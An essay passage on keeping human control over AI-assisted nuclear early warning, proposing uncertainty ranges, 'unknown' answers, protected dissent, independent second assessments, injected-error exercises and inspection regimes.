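Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that people should always be able to check AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems should still work if the AI fails. An inspector could test both by switching off the AI during an exercise and timing how long officers took to reach an assessment. The test would need to be repeated after the system is no longer new, because officers who have used a merged display for years may have forgotten how to read the separate feeds.

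### Ranges and the answer "unknown"

A range would convey some of the uncertainty that a single score leaves out. "Sixty to ninety per cent" takes about two seconds to say and shows a listener that the estimate is rough. In 2012 Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice, using forecasts of the overnight temperature. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions. This suggests that ordinary people can use stated uncertainty, though road crews, unlike nuclear decision-makers, can repeat their decision every winter night and learn from the results.

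An inspector could check uncertainty ranges against later measurements, such as where a test missile lands. About 90% of the results should fall inside the 90% ranges. The inspector should also check how wide the ranges are, because a wide enough range will always contain the result. No such check exists for the probability of a nuclear attack, so a range for that would still depend on judgement.

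Allowing software to answer "unknown" would prevent some confident guesses about unfamiliar data. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 tracks and gets 50 wrong. It is then changed to answer "unknown" in place of its 100 least certain classifications, 30 of which were wrong. It would make 20 errors in the other 900, or about 2% instead of 5%, but officers would have to examine 100 tracks themselves, including 70 that the software would have classified correctly.

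That workload would be heaviest in a war, when jamming might make most tracks look strange. Engineers have long known how to build systems that can decline to answer, but a system's estimate of its own uncertainty tends to get worse on unfamiliar data, when officers need that estimate most. An inspector could test the system with simulated data from new missile types, data from damaged sensors and nonsense inputs, and count how often it answered "unknown". The test should also include ordinary launches, because otherwise a system that always answered "unknown" would pass.

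Human warning teams could also use an explicit "cannot tell" answer. On Blair's timeline, they report no, medium or high confidence. "No confidence" might mean that the evidence points to a false alarm or that nobody can tell, and the difference matters to a president.

### Dissent and a second assessment

A protected channel for dissent would let an officer with contrary evidence reach someone senior without needing a superior's permission or being punished afterwards. The protection must cover officers who turn out to be wrong. Amoroso and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that people can blame software if they follow it, but take the blame themselves if they override it and the override fails. Warning crews who saw colleagues fired for taking eight minutes over a false alarm would also have had a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

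Disagreement helped groups make better decisions in a 2006 laboratory experiment. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues divided information about job candidates among the members of three-person groups. Groups whose members initially preferred different candidates chose the best one more often than groups that initially agreed, even when nobody had preferred that candidate at first. Those groups had time to talk, but open debate would be too slow for a warning call. A faster rule would require the assessing commander to state the main reason for doubt and keep one line open for anyone with evidence against the assessment. A mistaken objection could still delay the response to a real attack, so the commander would need a time limit for dealing with objections.

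During an exercise, an inspector could give one junior officer evidence that the warning was false and check whether that evidence reached the person playing the president. Promotion records might show whether officers who had dissented were promoted less often afterward.

An independent second assessment would mainly protect against shared faults. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. If two models each give a false alarm in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01% of cases. But if half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as the same mislabelled training images, both will be wrong in about 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often, and the president would still hear that two systems agreed.

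A second team working at the same time requires more staff but adds little delay unless the teams disagree. If a warning counted only when both accepted it, and each missed 1% of real attacks independently, the pair would miss about 2%. Officials would have to decide before a crisis whether to accept that. An inspector could test the teams' independence much better by giving both the same difficult cases and counting how often they made the same mistake than by checking that they work in separate offices.

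### Exercises with injected errors

Officers who almost never see a failure get little practice at recognising one. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for target objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Exercise planners can expose officers to more failures by inserting false tracks, broken sensors and misleading summaries, as well as simulated attacks that the software fails to flag.

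The evidence that operators benefit from experiencing an automated aid's failures in training is encouraging but incomplete. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its advice more carefully, but some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software.

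The main drawbacks of exercises with injected errors are the staff time they take and the risk that they cause a false alarm. In 1979, test material simulating an attack reached NORAD's live display, so planners would have to keep the injected errors on separate equipment.

These exercises would also let an inspector test directly whether staff are making a real choice. Suppose a staff approves 99% of correct recommendations and 90% of wrong ones. Its approval is then only 1.1 times as probable for a correct recommendation as for a wrong one, so it provides very little evidence that a recommendation is correct. If the staff approved only 10% of the wrong ones, approval would be 9.9 times as probable for a correct recommendation. In both cases, an official who looked only at the signatures would see that a human had approved nearly every correct recommendation.

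The inspector should choose the errors and keep them secret until the exercise starts. The results would still be rough, because a staff that rejected 30 injected errors out of 30 could have a true failure rate of up to about 10%, and a president would never take part in that many exercises. Shanahan calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

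### Who could inspect

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Kimball proposes that they report to a standing group of government experts. Domestic auditors with security clearances could carry out most of the tests above. The General Accounting Office set a precedent when it examined the American warning system in the 1980s.

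Foreign inspectors would find it much harder to verify human control. A government that showed a rival its detection thresholds would help the rival evade detection or trigger a false alarm. The government could also change its software the day after the inspectors left. Rival states could probably do no more than publish their rules, define what they mean by AI, and describe how they test their staff. These disclosures could reveal that a state had no rules, but they wouldn't prove that a state followed the rules it published.

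### Human staffs filter too

A sceptic could argue that AI adds nothing new, because staffs have always left out doubts, sources and options. That is a good reason to apply the measures to people as well, and nearly all the measures would have been useful in 1980 or 1984.

But when software replaces people, offices that share a model may also share its mistakes, whereas separate analysts will often make different ones. An officer can be asked for reasons and held responsible for carelessness, but nobody can discipline a language model, and its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. One advantage of software is that an inspector could test a model on 10,000 versions of the same false alarm and keep every answer, which would be impossible with a crew.

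The sceptic could also argue that officers who often overrule more accurate software will usually add errors. The case for keeping the checks is that a real attack would be very different from the tests, and that somebody has to answer for the decision. People who expect future software to handle unfamiliar events better than officers could reasonably want fewer checks. Tests on simulated attacks can inform that disagreement but can't settle it.

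### More context for a leader with no time

Too much context could overwhelm a president. Agahi warns that more information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and Amoroso and colleagues want designers to avoid giving users irrelevant or excessive information. But engineers, duty officers and exercise planners would do most of the work these measures require, and the president could receive a message as short as this: "Sixty to ninety per cent. One satellite system, sorted by software, no radar yet. The main doubt is a computer fault. The second team cannot confirm it."

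At an ordinary speaking pace this takes about 11 seconds, or 3% of a six-minute decision. To keep it short, officers could include only doubts that might change the decision. The difference between 200 and 220 missiles would hardly matter to most presidents, but they would need to know whether the radars should have detected something by now. Each doubt must also be specific to the warning. If officers mentioned a possible computer fault every time, presidents would learn to ignore it, or would hesitate just as much over a real attack.

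An attack from nearby submarines might leave only two minutes for the president, who could still hear the 27 words but probably couldn't ask a question about them and get a useful answer. The president would still authorise any launch and be legally free to refuse, but would have to take the evidence on trust. Better software can't do much about that. A government that wants its leader to be able to question the evidence would have to plan to decide later, which is one reason to consider Kimball's proposal that nuclear-armed states move away from prompt retaliation.
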